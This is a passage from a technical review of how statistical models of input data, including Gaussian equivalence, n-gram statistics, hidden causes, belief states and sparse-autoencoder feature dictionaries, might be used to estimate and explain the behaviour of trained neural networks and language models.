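Here μ_w is the average of the fitted weights over possible training sets, z is an independent standard Gaussian variable and α is a constant. The randomness of the training set contributes Gaussian noise, αz, but the distribution of the informative part, μ_w·x, depends on how the data are distributed along μ_w. The score is therefore Gaussian only if μ_w·x is. The derivation partly relies on a conjecture, but simulations support it. In one simulation, where each feature tended to take one of two values, matched Gaussian data gave the right error when the loss was the squared error, but not when it also included the absolute error.

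Wen and colleagues built a counterexample from two tasks with the same Gaussian version. The inputs were Gaussian, but the features, which came from a random ReLU layer, were not. In one task, the right answer depended on a random combination of products of all the inputs, and the Gaussian prediction was correct. In the other, the right answer depended on a single direction u in the input space, and the prediction was wrong unless the training and test losses were both squared errors. The fitted score contained a term proportional to (u·x)² − 1, whose distribution is skewed, and adding more features did not remove the skew.

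Wen and colleagues repaired the prediction by keeping this one non-Gaussian component and treating everything else as Gaussian. They proved that this gives the correct errors for a large class of tasks when the numbers of features and examples grow with the square of the number of inputs. The repaired description is a little like the "advice" that ARC expects to need for trained networks, since it specifies one deviation from the Gaussian and ignores the rest. But they knew the direction u because they had defined the task. For a network trained on photographs, someone would have to find the important directions first.

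These theorems also cover only the errors of a fitted linear predictor, whereas a mechanistic estimate must cover the average behaviour of a deep network whose layers have all changed in training. Even for the single unit that separates two rectangles, the Gaussian theory predicted the test error correctly early in training but became inaccurate as higher cumulants began to matter.

### Statistics of text

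Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An *n-gram* is a sequence of n tokens. Single tokens are unigrams and pairs are bigrams. A bigram model predicts each token from the one before it, using counts from a body of text:

P(Obama | Barack) = (number of times "Barack Obama" occurs) / (number of times "Barack" occurs).

Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies are the textual equivalent of moments. Suppose X is 1 when the first token is "Barack" and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 when the second token is "Obama" and 0 otherwise. Their product is 1 only when both tokens are present, so E[XY] is the frequency of the pair. Longer n-grams correspond to higher moments. The full set of moments also includes the frequencies of combinations of tokens that are not next to each other, which the experiments left out.

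They used n-gram models to generate artificial text and gave it to Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The text had the same unigram or bigram frequencies as Pythia's training data but no other structure. On both kinds of text, Pythia's loss reached a low point after 64 to 256 training steps and then rose until about step 1,024. Accuracy on artificial photographs had followed a similar pattern, peaking and then declining.

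After that, the loss on this text fell again, probably for a different reason. By late in training, the 12-billion-parameter model's predictions improved over the course of each artificial sequence, which suggests that it was learning the sequence's statistics from its earlier part, an ability known as in-context learning. So a model may predict bigram text well at two points in training by different means, and good predictions alone don't show which one it is using.

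The same team tested text with the right 3-gram and 4-gram frequencies and found no such rise in loss. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) studies larger groups of tokens using simplified versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models. In these versions, which tokens influence one another depends only on their positions, and the only nonlinear step between layers is squaring. A model with n layers can represent interactions among at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens, which need not be next to each other. The models in the study had two, four and six layers, so their limits were 3, 9 and 33 tokens.

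They trained these models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and used them to rewrite stories one token at a time. With interactions limited to three tokens, one rewritten story included "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". They then trained an ordinary transformer to fill in missing words in the original stories and tested it on the rewritten ones during training. Its loss on stories with interactions among up to three tokens hardly changed after 10,000 steps. With up to nine tokens, the loss levelled off after about 30,000 steps, and with up to 33 it was still falling at 100,000. A small model that predicts the next token showed the same pattern. One weakness is that the rewritten stories may retain some of the originals' structure.

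### How often does an n-gram rule match a language model?

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares language models with 378 n-gram rules on real text. Each rule uses up to seven of the most recent tokens, and keeps each one, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard. It then counts which tokens follow the matching passages in the training data. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule matches that exact phrase and another matches any word in place of "tired".

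For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether the rule and the model gave the same most likely token. They agreed on 79% of tokens for a 160-million-parameter model on new stories from TinyStories, and on 68% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia.

These figures are high partly because Nguyen chose the rule after seeing the model's answer. A single fixed rule that always uses the longest recent sequence (up to seven tokens) found in the training data agreed with the models on only 56.7% of tokens in TinyStories and 43.9% in Wikipedia. Nguyen calls the results descriptions rather than explanations, because they don't predict which rule will fit a given case.

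The figures for the fixed rule are more relevant to an explanation, which has to predict the output without seeing it. But even these figures are calculated from the training data and the outputs, without using the network's weights. Nguyen found that rules tend to fit well where models trained on the same data in a different order make similar predictions. This helps identify the cases that rules can describe, but it requires training several models first.

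Rules that agree with the model on most tokens can still miss many of its correct predictions. The TinyStories model chose the correct next token 69.6% of the time. By Nguyen's main measure, the best rule disagreed with the model on 22% of tokens. If the model was right in all of those cases, the rules would miss nearly a third of its correct predictions. Disagreements also add up over longer passages. If agreement on each token were independent, 79% agreement per token would mean that the rules matched all of a 20-token sentence less than 1% of the time.

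### Larger and fully trained language models

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 snapshots of language models. The models had up to 12 billion parameters and included two designs other than the transformer. For each snapshot, they tried to predict the log probability it gave to a word from how common the word is, its 5-gram probability and how similar its meaning is to that of the surrounding words.

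Early in training, when word frequency had its greatest influence, the three numbers accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. Their share then fell, most of all in the largest models, but stayed above half. During this later period, the largest models also began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the larger models were probably using more complex cues by then.

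Simple statistics remain important inside a trained model. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched language models for small sets of parameters that would predict bigrams when all the others were set to zero, except those that convert tokens to and from numbers. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, keeping 0.17% of the parameters not used for this conversion was enough for the losses on individual tokens to have a correlation of 0.96 with those of a bigram model. The whole model's correlation was only 0.63, so its predictions had moved well away from bigrams.

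The same search finds weaker bigram subnetworks even in untrained models, so finding one doesn't prove that a model uses it. But fully trained models made much worse predictions when their bigram subnetworks were removed. This is better evidence than a match in behaviour, because it connects a statistic of the data to particular weights. The result suggests that an explanation of a language model could start from bigrams and then describe what the rest of the network adds, which would include most of what makes the model useful.

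It is also uncertain whether networks learn simple statistics first. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar and found that the models learned its most abstract, global statistics first and more local dependencies later. This doesn't fit well with a steady progression from short n-grams to longer ones. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that transformers do worse than simple counting when the n-gram probabilities are arbitrary.

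*Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how networks change during training, suggests that networks may just learn frequent patterns first, and that these are often simple in natural data. If so, the order of a statistic would be an unreliable guide to whether an input model needs it, because a common six-word phrase could matter more than a rare pair of words.

The best way to settle this is to change the statistics of the training data and see how the model changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers seldom do this at a realistic scale because of the cost. Refinetti and colleagues could do it because CIFAR-10 is small. For large language models, most of the evidence is correlations between outputs and counts from the training data.

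Such correlations are least informative about rare and difficult behaviour. Nguyen gives the example of writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, which clearly takes more than matching recent tokens to passages in the training data. If one token in 10,000 depended on such an ability, an n-gram account that got all those tokens wrong would lose only 0.01 percentage points of agreement.

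## Can hidden causes account for the correlations?

A table of covariances shows which pixels vary together, but not why. A latent-variable model explains these correlations by a hidden cause, and specifies the probability of each observation given each state of that cause.

In the simplest models of this kind, the observed variables become independent once we fix the cause. Two pixels tend to be bright together because the same light falls on both. Among photographs taken in the same light, however, one bright pixel may give no further information about the other. If h is the hidden cause and x₁, …, xₙ are the observed variables, this *conditional independence* means that

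P(x₁, …, xₙ | h) = P(x₁ | h) × … × P(xₙ | h),

where the bar means "given". Averaging over the possible values of h, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the probability of the observations themselves.

The presumption of independence still applies, but now conditional on the hidden cause. We presume that the pixels are independent given the light, until somebody points out something else they share, such as a shadow. If there are several hidden causes, we presume that these are independent of one another too.

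### Twenty pixels and one light

The unit in the earlier example outputs 1 when all 20 of its pixels are bright. Suppose the light is on in 10% of photographs, and each pixel is bright with a probability of 0.91 when the light is on and 0.01 when it is off. Any one pixel is then bright with a probability of

0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1,

as before. Given the light, the pixels are independent, so the probability that all 20 are bright is

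0.1 × 0.91²⁰ + 0.9 × 0.01²⁰ ≈ 0.1 × 0.152 ≈ 0.015.

The second term is negligible, so this is the rate of 1.5% given earlier.

Covariances alone would not have been enough to predict the unit's average output. Any two pixels in this model have a correlation of 0.81, but a Gaussian with the same means and covariances gives an average output of about 0.0013, less than a tenth of the true value. This is because about 18 of the 20 pixels are bright when the light is on and almost none when it is off, while the Gaussian replaces these two clusters with a single peak around the mean of 2 bright pixels.

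The latent-variable model is also shorter. It needs 41 numbers even if every pixel has its own two probabilities, while the Gaussian needs 230. For an image of 784 pixels, the latent-variable model needs 1,569 numbers and the Gaussian about 308,000.

A hidden cause does not always save space, though. For the three XOR pixels, a cause with fewer than four values can't reproduce the data, and a cause with four values has one for each possible pattern, so the model is just a list of the inputs.

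We could use such a model in a mechanistic estimate by carrying the statistics through the network separately for each value of the cause and averaging the results. The example would need one calculation for lit photographs and one for unlit ones, but 30 on-or-off causes would need about a billion. We could instead treat the generator as extra layers at the front of the network. The inputs to the combined network would then be the hidden variables, which are independent, like the inputs in the Alignment Research Center's work on wide random networks. The difficulty would then be in the weights of the extra layers, which are unlikely to look random because they describe real data.

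### The hidden manifold model

Researchers have studied several artificial sources of data with known hidden causes. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (Goldt, Mézard and colleagues, 2019) introduces one that imitates a property of images. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and those that look like photographs lie close to a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Earlier studies estimated that the manifold has about 14 dimensions for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and about 35 for CIFAR-10, whose images each consist of 3,072 numbers.

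In the *hidden manifold model*, each input starts as D independent standard Gaussian numbers, c₁ to c_D, which give its position on the manifold. Each of the N pixels is a fixed weighted sum of these numbers, passed through a nonlinear function f:

xᵢ = f((c₁F₁ᵢ + … + c_D F_Dᵢ)/√D).

This is a generator with one layer. A "teacher" network computes the right answer from the hidden numbers, and a "student" network has to learn it from the pixels alone.

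The pixels are correlated and not Gaussian. But when N and D are large, the weighted sums in the student's first layer are jointly Gaussian, provided that the student's weights don't line up too closely with F. This is a version of the Gaussian equivalence described earlier. The function f affects the result only through three averages over a standard Gaussian variable u:

a = E[f(u)], b = E[u·f(u)] and q = E[f(u)²].

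For example, if f keeps only the sign, so that every pixel is +1 or −1, then a = 0, q = 1 and b² is about 0.64. A linear function of the hidden numbers then accounts for about 64% of each pixel's variance, and the other 36% acts like independent noise, even though no noise was added.

The covariance between the sums of two student units, k and l, is

(q − a² − b²)·W_kl + b²·Σ_kl.

W_kl measures how similar the two units' weights are, so it depends only on the network. The three averages depend only on the input model. Σ_kl depends on both, because it compares the units' weights after combining them with F.

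Goldt and colleagues used it to derive equations for the student's error throughout training. The predicted error and the predicted similarities between units closely matched a single simulated training run with 10,000 pixels, 100 hidden numbers, and two units each in the teacher and the student.

The comparison with real images was only qualitative. When the researchers trained networks of several sizes to tell odd digits from even ones, the networks first reached about the same error as a network with a single hidden unit, and the larger ones later reached a lower error. The same happened on data from the hidden manifold model.

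Goldt and colleagues also trained 100 networks for one pass through CIFAR-10. Every network classified some easy images correctly and some hard images incorrectly. Data from the hidden manifold model also contained easy and hard cases, but independent Gaussian inputs did not. However, these cases also appeared when the teacher computed labels from the pixels instead of the hidden coordinates. The test is therefore stronger evidence for the role of correlated inputs than for the idea that labels depend on hidden coordinates. Goldt and colleagues did not fit F to photographs, so the model does not predict accuracy on them.

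### The Random Hierarchy Model

All the causes in the hidden manifold model act directly on the pixels. But images and sentences seem to have parts within parts, as a face contains eyes and an eye contains edges. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces the *Random Hierarchy Model*, an artificial source of data with this structure.

Each input starts as a class label. A *production rule* replaces the label with a string of s symbols, then further rules replace each symbol with s more, and so on for L rounds. The final string of sᴸ symbols is the input, and the intermediate symbols are hidden, or latent, variables. Every label or symbol has m equally likely alternative strings, called synonyms. The researchers choose the rules at random but never let two different symbols produce the same string, so the input determines every hidden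 symbol above it. Given a hidden symbol, the part of the input below it is independent of everything else.

With eight classes, alphabets of eight symbols, eight synonyms for each symbol, pairs (s = 2) and three rounds, there are 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Networks with two layers needed a number of training examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. Deep convolutional networks needed only about

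P* = n_c·mᴸ,

where n_c is the number of classes. In this case, P* is 8 × 8³ = 4,096.

The formula comes from working out when a network could identify synonyms by counting. Synonyms stand for the same hidden symbol, so within any class they are as common as each other, while other strings usually differ in frequency. If v is the number of symbols in each alphabet, these differences have a relative size of about √(mv/mᴸ). With P training examples, random error in the counts has a relative size of about √(n_c·mv/P). The differences and the error are equal in size when P = n_c·mᴸ, and v cancels out.

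To see what the layers had learned, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced strings with their synonyms and measured how much each layer's activations changed. After training on about P* examples, the second layer barely responded to swaps between lowest-level synonyms, and the third layer barely responded to swaps one level up. The network had learned to represent the hidden symbol regardless of which of its strings appeared.

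They also made a version of the data in which every string was equally common in every class. Deep networks trained on it stayed close to chance, even after seeing over 90% of all possible inputs, especially when the alphabet had more than two symbols. So a hierarchy was not enough for the networks to learn, and they also needed simple correlations that revealed the hidden symbols.

The production rules are the input model here, and P* is a prediction about training, not about any particular set of weights. Only the synonym test examines the trained network. Its result suggests that an explanation could combine the two parts by replacing each string with its hidden symbol as it passes through the layers. This would shorten the description of the activations by a factor of s at each level.

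Later work has proved results about learning in this model. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that each layer of a deep convolutional network can learn a proxy for the true rules from inputs and labels alone. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) gives an algorithm and proves that it recovers the hidden symbols. The algorithm groups strings by the contexts in which they occur, treats each group as a hidden symbol and repeats the process one level up.

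The assumptions that make the model tractable also make it unlike natural data. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) notes that belief propagation, a standard algorithm, can calculate exact probabilities for the hidden symbols because every input has the same tree. It also explains that without a rule against ambiguity, randomly chosen grammars would typically produce almost independent symbols. Natural language is full of ambiguity but still has strong correlations, so its rules can't be much like random ones.

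Another problem matters more for estimating rare events. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) points out that all valid inputs in the basic model are equally likely.

Cagnetta and colleagues compared the formula with real images. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, it gives a P* of roughly 1,000 to 30,000 images for CIFAR-10's ten classes, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But the range is wide, and they chose the numbers of levels and synonyms because they seemed reasonable, without measuring them.

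### Beliefs about hidden states

Text arrives one token at a time, so its hidden causes can change as it goes on. A *hidden Markov model* has a set of hidden states. At each step it produces a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Anyone predicting the next token has to work out from the earlier ones how likely each hidden state is. This list of probabilities is called a *belief state*, though it doesn't imply belief in the ordinary sense.

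*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that repeatedly emits 0, 1 and then a random bit. Suppose a reader starts at an unknown point and sees a 1. This is either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1, and the first is twice as likely. The reader should therefore expect the random bit next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next token is another 1, it must be the random bit, so the token after it must be 0.

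In general, if η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then after token x it becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i produces x and moves to state j. With these probabilities, Bayes' rule gives the updated distribution over the hidden state after x is observed.

Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to predict the next token would represent the whole belief state. They looked for it in the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token and that each layer adds to. For one source with three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the possible points form a fractal. A linear formula recovered this fractal from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream, including for inputs not used to fit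 the formula. When they instead fitted the formula to belief states shuffled among the inputs, it placed every input near the centre of the triangle.

Another source produced two random bits followed by their exclusive or. As with the XOR pixels, no two bits are correlated. The source has 36 belief states, some of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. The distances between true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between the network's representations of them, compared with 31% for distances between next-bit predictions. The network therefore kept information that it would need only for predicting later bits. No single layer contained the full belief state, but all the layers together did.

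In these experiments, the input model predicts what information the network should contain, but the weights determine how the network obtains it. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network applies Bayes' rule. They also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the XOR source perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. A correct input model is therefore not enough to predict a network's internal representation.

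### From small transformers to language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six language models already trained on ordinary data, the largest with nine billion parameters. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, for each combination of language model and hidden Markov model, a linear formula applied to the best layer accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation in the belief states.

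The researchers then changed the activations for the last ten letters to match a different belief state. In the later layers, this moved the model's predictions towards those that the new belief state implied, while inserting a random belief state did not. This is stronger evidence than the linear formula alone, because it shows that the activations affect the output. However, the belief state determines the next-token probabilities, so the change may have worked only by altering information about those probabilities. The researchers also selected sources that the models could predict well. Activations from sequences with little or no hidden structure sometimes gave surprisingly good fits too, which suggests that the method's flexibility accounts for part of the high figures.

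Strings of three letters are very different from prose. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a known cause in more realistic text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions taken from a feature dictionary. The active direction stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then changed to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring.

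A small transformer trained on these documents had no access to the hidden direction, but a linear formula applied to its activations accounted for 49% of the variation in the ideal belief states and identified the active direction 58% of the time. An ideal observer with full knowledge of the source would identify it 76% of the time. For a transformer trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, the formula accounted for 41% of the variation. Most of the 49% therefore came from recognising the eight directions, and only a small part from learning how they follow one another.

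The ring itself gave clearer evidence. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction, using only text from before the first change of direction so that traces of a previous direction could not create a ring by accident. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight items on a ring, the true order fitted these averages best. For networks that had never seen the ring, the true order ranked near the middle. So a hidden cause can affect a network's representation even when it has only a minor influence on otherwise ordinary text.

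### Different causes with the same statistics

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the hidden causes because they had built them in. For photographs and prose, someone has to infer the causes, and the wrong ones can fit the measured statistics perfectly. The table shows three versions of the model with one light. In each, every pixel is bright 10% of the time and any two pixels have a correlation of 0.81.

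| Light is on | Pixel is bright when on | Pixel is bright when off | Three given pixels all bright | All 20 bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | 0.829 | 0 | 6.9% | 0.28% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.01 | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| 8.3% | 1 | 0.019 | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The estimates for the unit differ by a factor of almost 30. The models behind them all correctly include a light shared by the pixels, but means and covariances alone are not enough to choose between them. Counting how often three pixels are bright together would be enough here, but a realistic model with many causes might require statistics of much higher order.

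The same uncertainty arises on a larger scale when choosing between hierarchical models of images. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the Random Hierarchy Model as one option and self-similar fractals as another. Both produce structure at many scales, but their hidden variables are quite different.

Even complete knowledge of the input distribution would not identify the causes. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate exactly the same sequences. They reply that a natural minimal description still exists, which treats two histories as equivalent if they imply the same probabilities for everything that could follow. They expect networks to represent belief states over the states of this minimal model.

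This ambiguity doesn't make a mechanistic estimate less accurate. The network receives only the observed input, so two latent-variable models that give every input the same probability also predict the same average behaviour. Errors arise when a model matches the data on the statistics someone checked but differs from it in other ways. An explanation can therefore use hidden causes that aren't real, but then we can't claim that it shows what the network represents.

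In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) question whether it makes sense to look for a single true model of the data. They point out that nobody thinks a convolutional network trained on CIFAR learns the exact distribution of its images. They still expect the structure of the data to shape the structure of the network, and suggest that the relevant structure consists of algorithms.

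*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) defends simplified settings in general by comparing them with the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and use to build intuition. It also says real data distributions "have defied simple characterization". The comparison supports using artificial data to learn how networks behave, but a simplified data source can't serve as the input model for a network that reads ordinary text.

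### Signs of hidden causes in real data

A better reply to these doubts is to derive a prediction from a latent-variable model and test it on real data. In a hierarchy, changing one hidden symbol changes everything below it. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) therefore predicted that when a diffusion model restores an input partly covered with noise, the changes will occur in correlated chunks, which will become very large near a particular noise level. They found this pattern in both images and text. This is evidence of structure at several scales, although the diffusion model is itself a network and may contribute to the pattern.

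Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, tested a more specific cause, the time of year. Language models represent the twelve months roughly as a circle. In Wikipedia, how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. The researchers explained both facts by supposing that a hidden season t affects many words, including "ski" and "beach". If word i is most common at season tᵢ, then

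P(i | t) = P(i)·[1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. Presuming that words are independent given the season, and averaging over the year, gives

P(i, j) = P(i)·P(j)·[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K depends only on the time between the two words' seasons. If g is a simple cosine that varies between −1 and 1, for example, words from the same season occur together 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, and words from opposite seasons half as often.

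If the season is a shared cause, the months' positions should also be recoverable from other words. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the statistics on how often months occur together and calculated word representations from what remained. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Adding a few strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the order, but adding number words was not. This is good evidence for a hidden cause in natural text, because the result could not have been predicted from how often the months occur together. However, the theory covers simple word representations, and the researchers chose the time of year as the hidden cause because they already knew about it.

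Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find hidden causes without choosing them in advance. The method searches a feature dictionary for groups of directions whose activations fill a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, as belief states would. It found all five known components of an artificial source. In Google's language model Gemma-2-9B, it found 13 candidate groups. For five of them, the position within the shape sometimes predicted the next token better than any single direction did, which was not true for any of three randomly formed groups.

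Only one of the five also did well when Levinson pushed the model's activations towards the corners and checked the resulting text. Its corners seemed to correspond to writing in the third, first and second person. But a second language model, used as a judge, could not reliably recognise text from the second-person corner, and the score was only slightly higher than the best random group's. Since nobody knows the true hidden causes of ordinary text, Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

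Some predictions may not need hidden causes. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós et al., 2026) uses two measurements to predict how quickly a language model's loss falls as its training text grows. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards its limit roughly as n^(−γ).

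As in the argument about synonyms, a model can use a correlation only if it exceeds the random error in the training data. With P training tokens, that error is about 1/√P, so the usable context grows as P^(1/(2β)). The part of the loss that more data can remove should then fall as P^(−γ/(2β)). This prediction agreed well with experiments on TinyStories and Wikipedia articles, using two transformer designs.

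A hidden hierarchy could explain why the correlations fall off so slowly, but the prediction uses only the measured rates, with no model of what causes them. The calculation assumes that the network quickly learns to use whatever context is available, and the researchers expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. They estimated γ from the losses of trained networks, because counting long sequences would take far too much text.

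## Can a dictionary of learned features serve as the input model?

Researchers had built in or already suspected most of the hidden causes described so far. A feature dictionary is a way to learn candidate causes from the data. It assumes that each cause adds its own fixed direction to the input and that only a few causes are present at a time. Lighting, for example, is represented as a direction with a strength.

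### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

The method comes from *sparse coding*, which the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied to photographs of natural scenes in 1996. They looked for a set of small patterns from which they could build any patch of a photograph by adding together a few, each with its own strength. The patterns they found looked like short pieces of edge, and simple cells in the visual cortex respond to much the same patterns.

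Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, state the problem in a general form. Let x be a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a patch. Let v₁ to v_m be the directions in the dictionary and a₁ to a_m their strengths, none of them negative. Sparse coding looks for the directions and strengths that minimise the total, over all the data, of

‖x − (a₁v₁ + … + a_m v_m)‖² + λ(a₁ + … + a_m).

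The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength, weighted by the constant λ. No direction can be longer than 1, because otherwise longer directions with smaller strengths could give the same reconstruction with a lower penalty.

The penalty favours explanations with few features. Suppose x is (1, 1) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). The first two directions reproduce x with a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. The diagonal alone reproduces x with a strength of 1.41, so its penalty is lower.

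Sparse coding searches for the best strengths separately for every x. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with one layer of a neural network, the encoder, which computes each strength as ReLU(w_j·x + b_j). A second layer, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results. Training adjusts both layers to reduce the loss used in sparse coding. The encoder of the popular TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero, which replaces the penalty in the loss.

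Researchers mostly train SAEs on a language model's activations, not on its inputs. The resulting dictionary could still be the starting point for a mechanistic estimate of the layers that follow, but it would not explain what the earlier layers did.

### The probability model behind the loss

A list of directions is not yet an input model, because it doesn't include how often each one is present. Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson (2024), in *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, show that the SAE loss already implies an answer. Suppose that every strength a_j comes independently from an exponential distribution, whose density r·e^(−ra) falls steadily as the strength a grows. Adding up the features, plus Gaussian noise with variance s² in each number, gives

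x = a₁v₁ + … + a_m v_m + noise.

Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the joint density of x and the strengths is then

‖x − (a₁v₁ + … + a_m v_m)‖²/(2s²) + r(a₁ + … + a_m).

Multiplying this by 2s² gives the SAE loss, with λ = 2rs². An encoder that minimises the loss therefore finds the most probable strengths, assuming the strengths are independent of one another.

The independence comes from the penalty, which has a separate term for each feature. A TopK SAE can't be read this way, because once k features are active, no others can be.

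The exponential distribution also describes real strengths poorly. It never gives exactly zero, so every x drawn from this model would contain a little of every feature in the dictionary. A better input model would use the measured distribution of each strength, including the share of inputs in which the feature is absent.

With that change, the model's predictions can differ greatly from a Gaussian's. Suppose two features are each present in 1% of inputs, and each adds 10 to the sum that a unit receives. The unit fires when the sum exceeds 15, so both features must be present. If the features are independent, the unit fires on one input in 10,000. A Gaussian with the same mean (0.2) and variance (1.98) gives a probability below 10⁻²⁵.

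### Independent linear features

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed using this kind of distribution at every layer of a network. It describes this as finding a set of directions for which the presumption of independence approximately holds. The model of each layer consists of feature directions v_j and a distribution Q_j for the strength of each feature.

The calculation starts from such a model of the inputs and follows the earlier layer-by-layer procedure. The projection step finds new features, and new distributions of their strengths, that minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution a step of the network produces and the new model. This procedure derives each layer's features from the previous layer's features and the weights, whereas an ordinary SAE learns them from samples.

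The divergence is hard to compute directly, because many combinations of strengths could have produced the same activations y. Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson use *variational inference*, which replaces the exact calculation with a bound. For each y, an encoder proposes a distribution Q(a|y) over the strengths, and

−log P(y) ≤ KL(Q(a|y) ‖ P(a)) − E_Q[log P(y|a)].

The first term on the right is large if the proposed strengths are unusual under the new model, and the second is large if they reconstruct y badly, so the two terms resemble those of the SAE loss. Averaging the right-hand side over y gives an upper bound on the divergence, apart from a constant that the new features don't affect. The method adjusts the features to lower this bound.

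We can compute the average without samples too. The encoder's proposal for a feature depends on only a few weighted sums of the activations. Before the nonlinearity, each weighted sum is made up of independent strengths plus Gaussian noise, so we can find its distribution by combining the distributions of these terms one at a time. To keep the calculation manageable, we allow each step of the network to apply a nonlinear function along only one direction.

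This calculation can account for events that no sample would contain. In ARC's example, a catastrophe detector responds when an output is too large in 20 directions at once. If a separate feature with a probability of 1/100 drives each direction, the estimated probability of a response is 10⁻⁴⁰. A feature present in one input in a trillion would also enter the loss with its correct probability, if the input model contained it.

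However, ARC admits that the loss favours features that describe typical behaviour. The KL divergence is an average, so errors about rare events hardly affect it. If an event has a probability of one in a billion and the new model underestimates that probability by a factor of a thousand, the divergence grows by about 6 × 10⁻⁹. Estimating a common feature's frequency at 49% instead of the true 50% adds about 2 × 10⁻⁴, over 30,000 times as much. ARC's example is a "lethality" feature, which could be informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing ordinary activations. It considers finding a better loss function a major open question.

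Christiano and colleagues list several other drawbacks. Since each step can be nonlinear in only one direction, a layer of 256 units takes 256 steps, with an approximation at each. The method can also distort the distribution even when the network step does nothing, for example if the inputs contain two on-or-off features at a small angle to each other. The bounds for successive layers also don't combine into a useful bound for the whole network.

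The paper proves that the loss can be calculated but doesn't test the method on a trained network. ARC also reported that in its experiments, layer-by-layer estimates of rare events had not outperformed importance sampling, which draws rare inputs more often and corrects for this afterwards.

### Features that depend on one another

The first drawback is the assumption that features are independent. The estimate of one in 10,000 in the example with two 1% features depends entirely on it. The unit fires on 1% of inputs if the second feature is present only when the first is, and it never fires if the two are never present together.

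A hierarchy can make two features active together or keep them from being active together. If a dictionary has one feature for dogs and another for spaniels, we would expect the dog feature to be active whenever the spaniel feature is. But *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes earlier work on *feature absorption*, which can have the opposite result. A dictionary may contain a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". The specific feature can replace the general one for that word, so the general feature stays off even though "lion" starts with L. A larger dictionary may also split a general feature into several specific ones.

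Features for different values of the same quantity also depend on one another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined concepts such as temperature, colour and the days of the week in the language model Llama 3.1-8B. The activations for such a concept lie on a curve or curved surface, and those for the days of the week form a loop. A small group of features could together reconstruct the whole shape, or each feature could cover only a small part of it.

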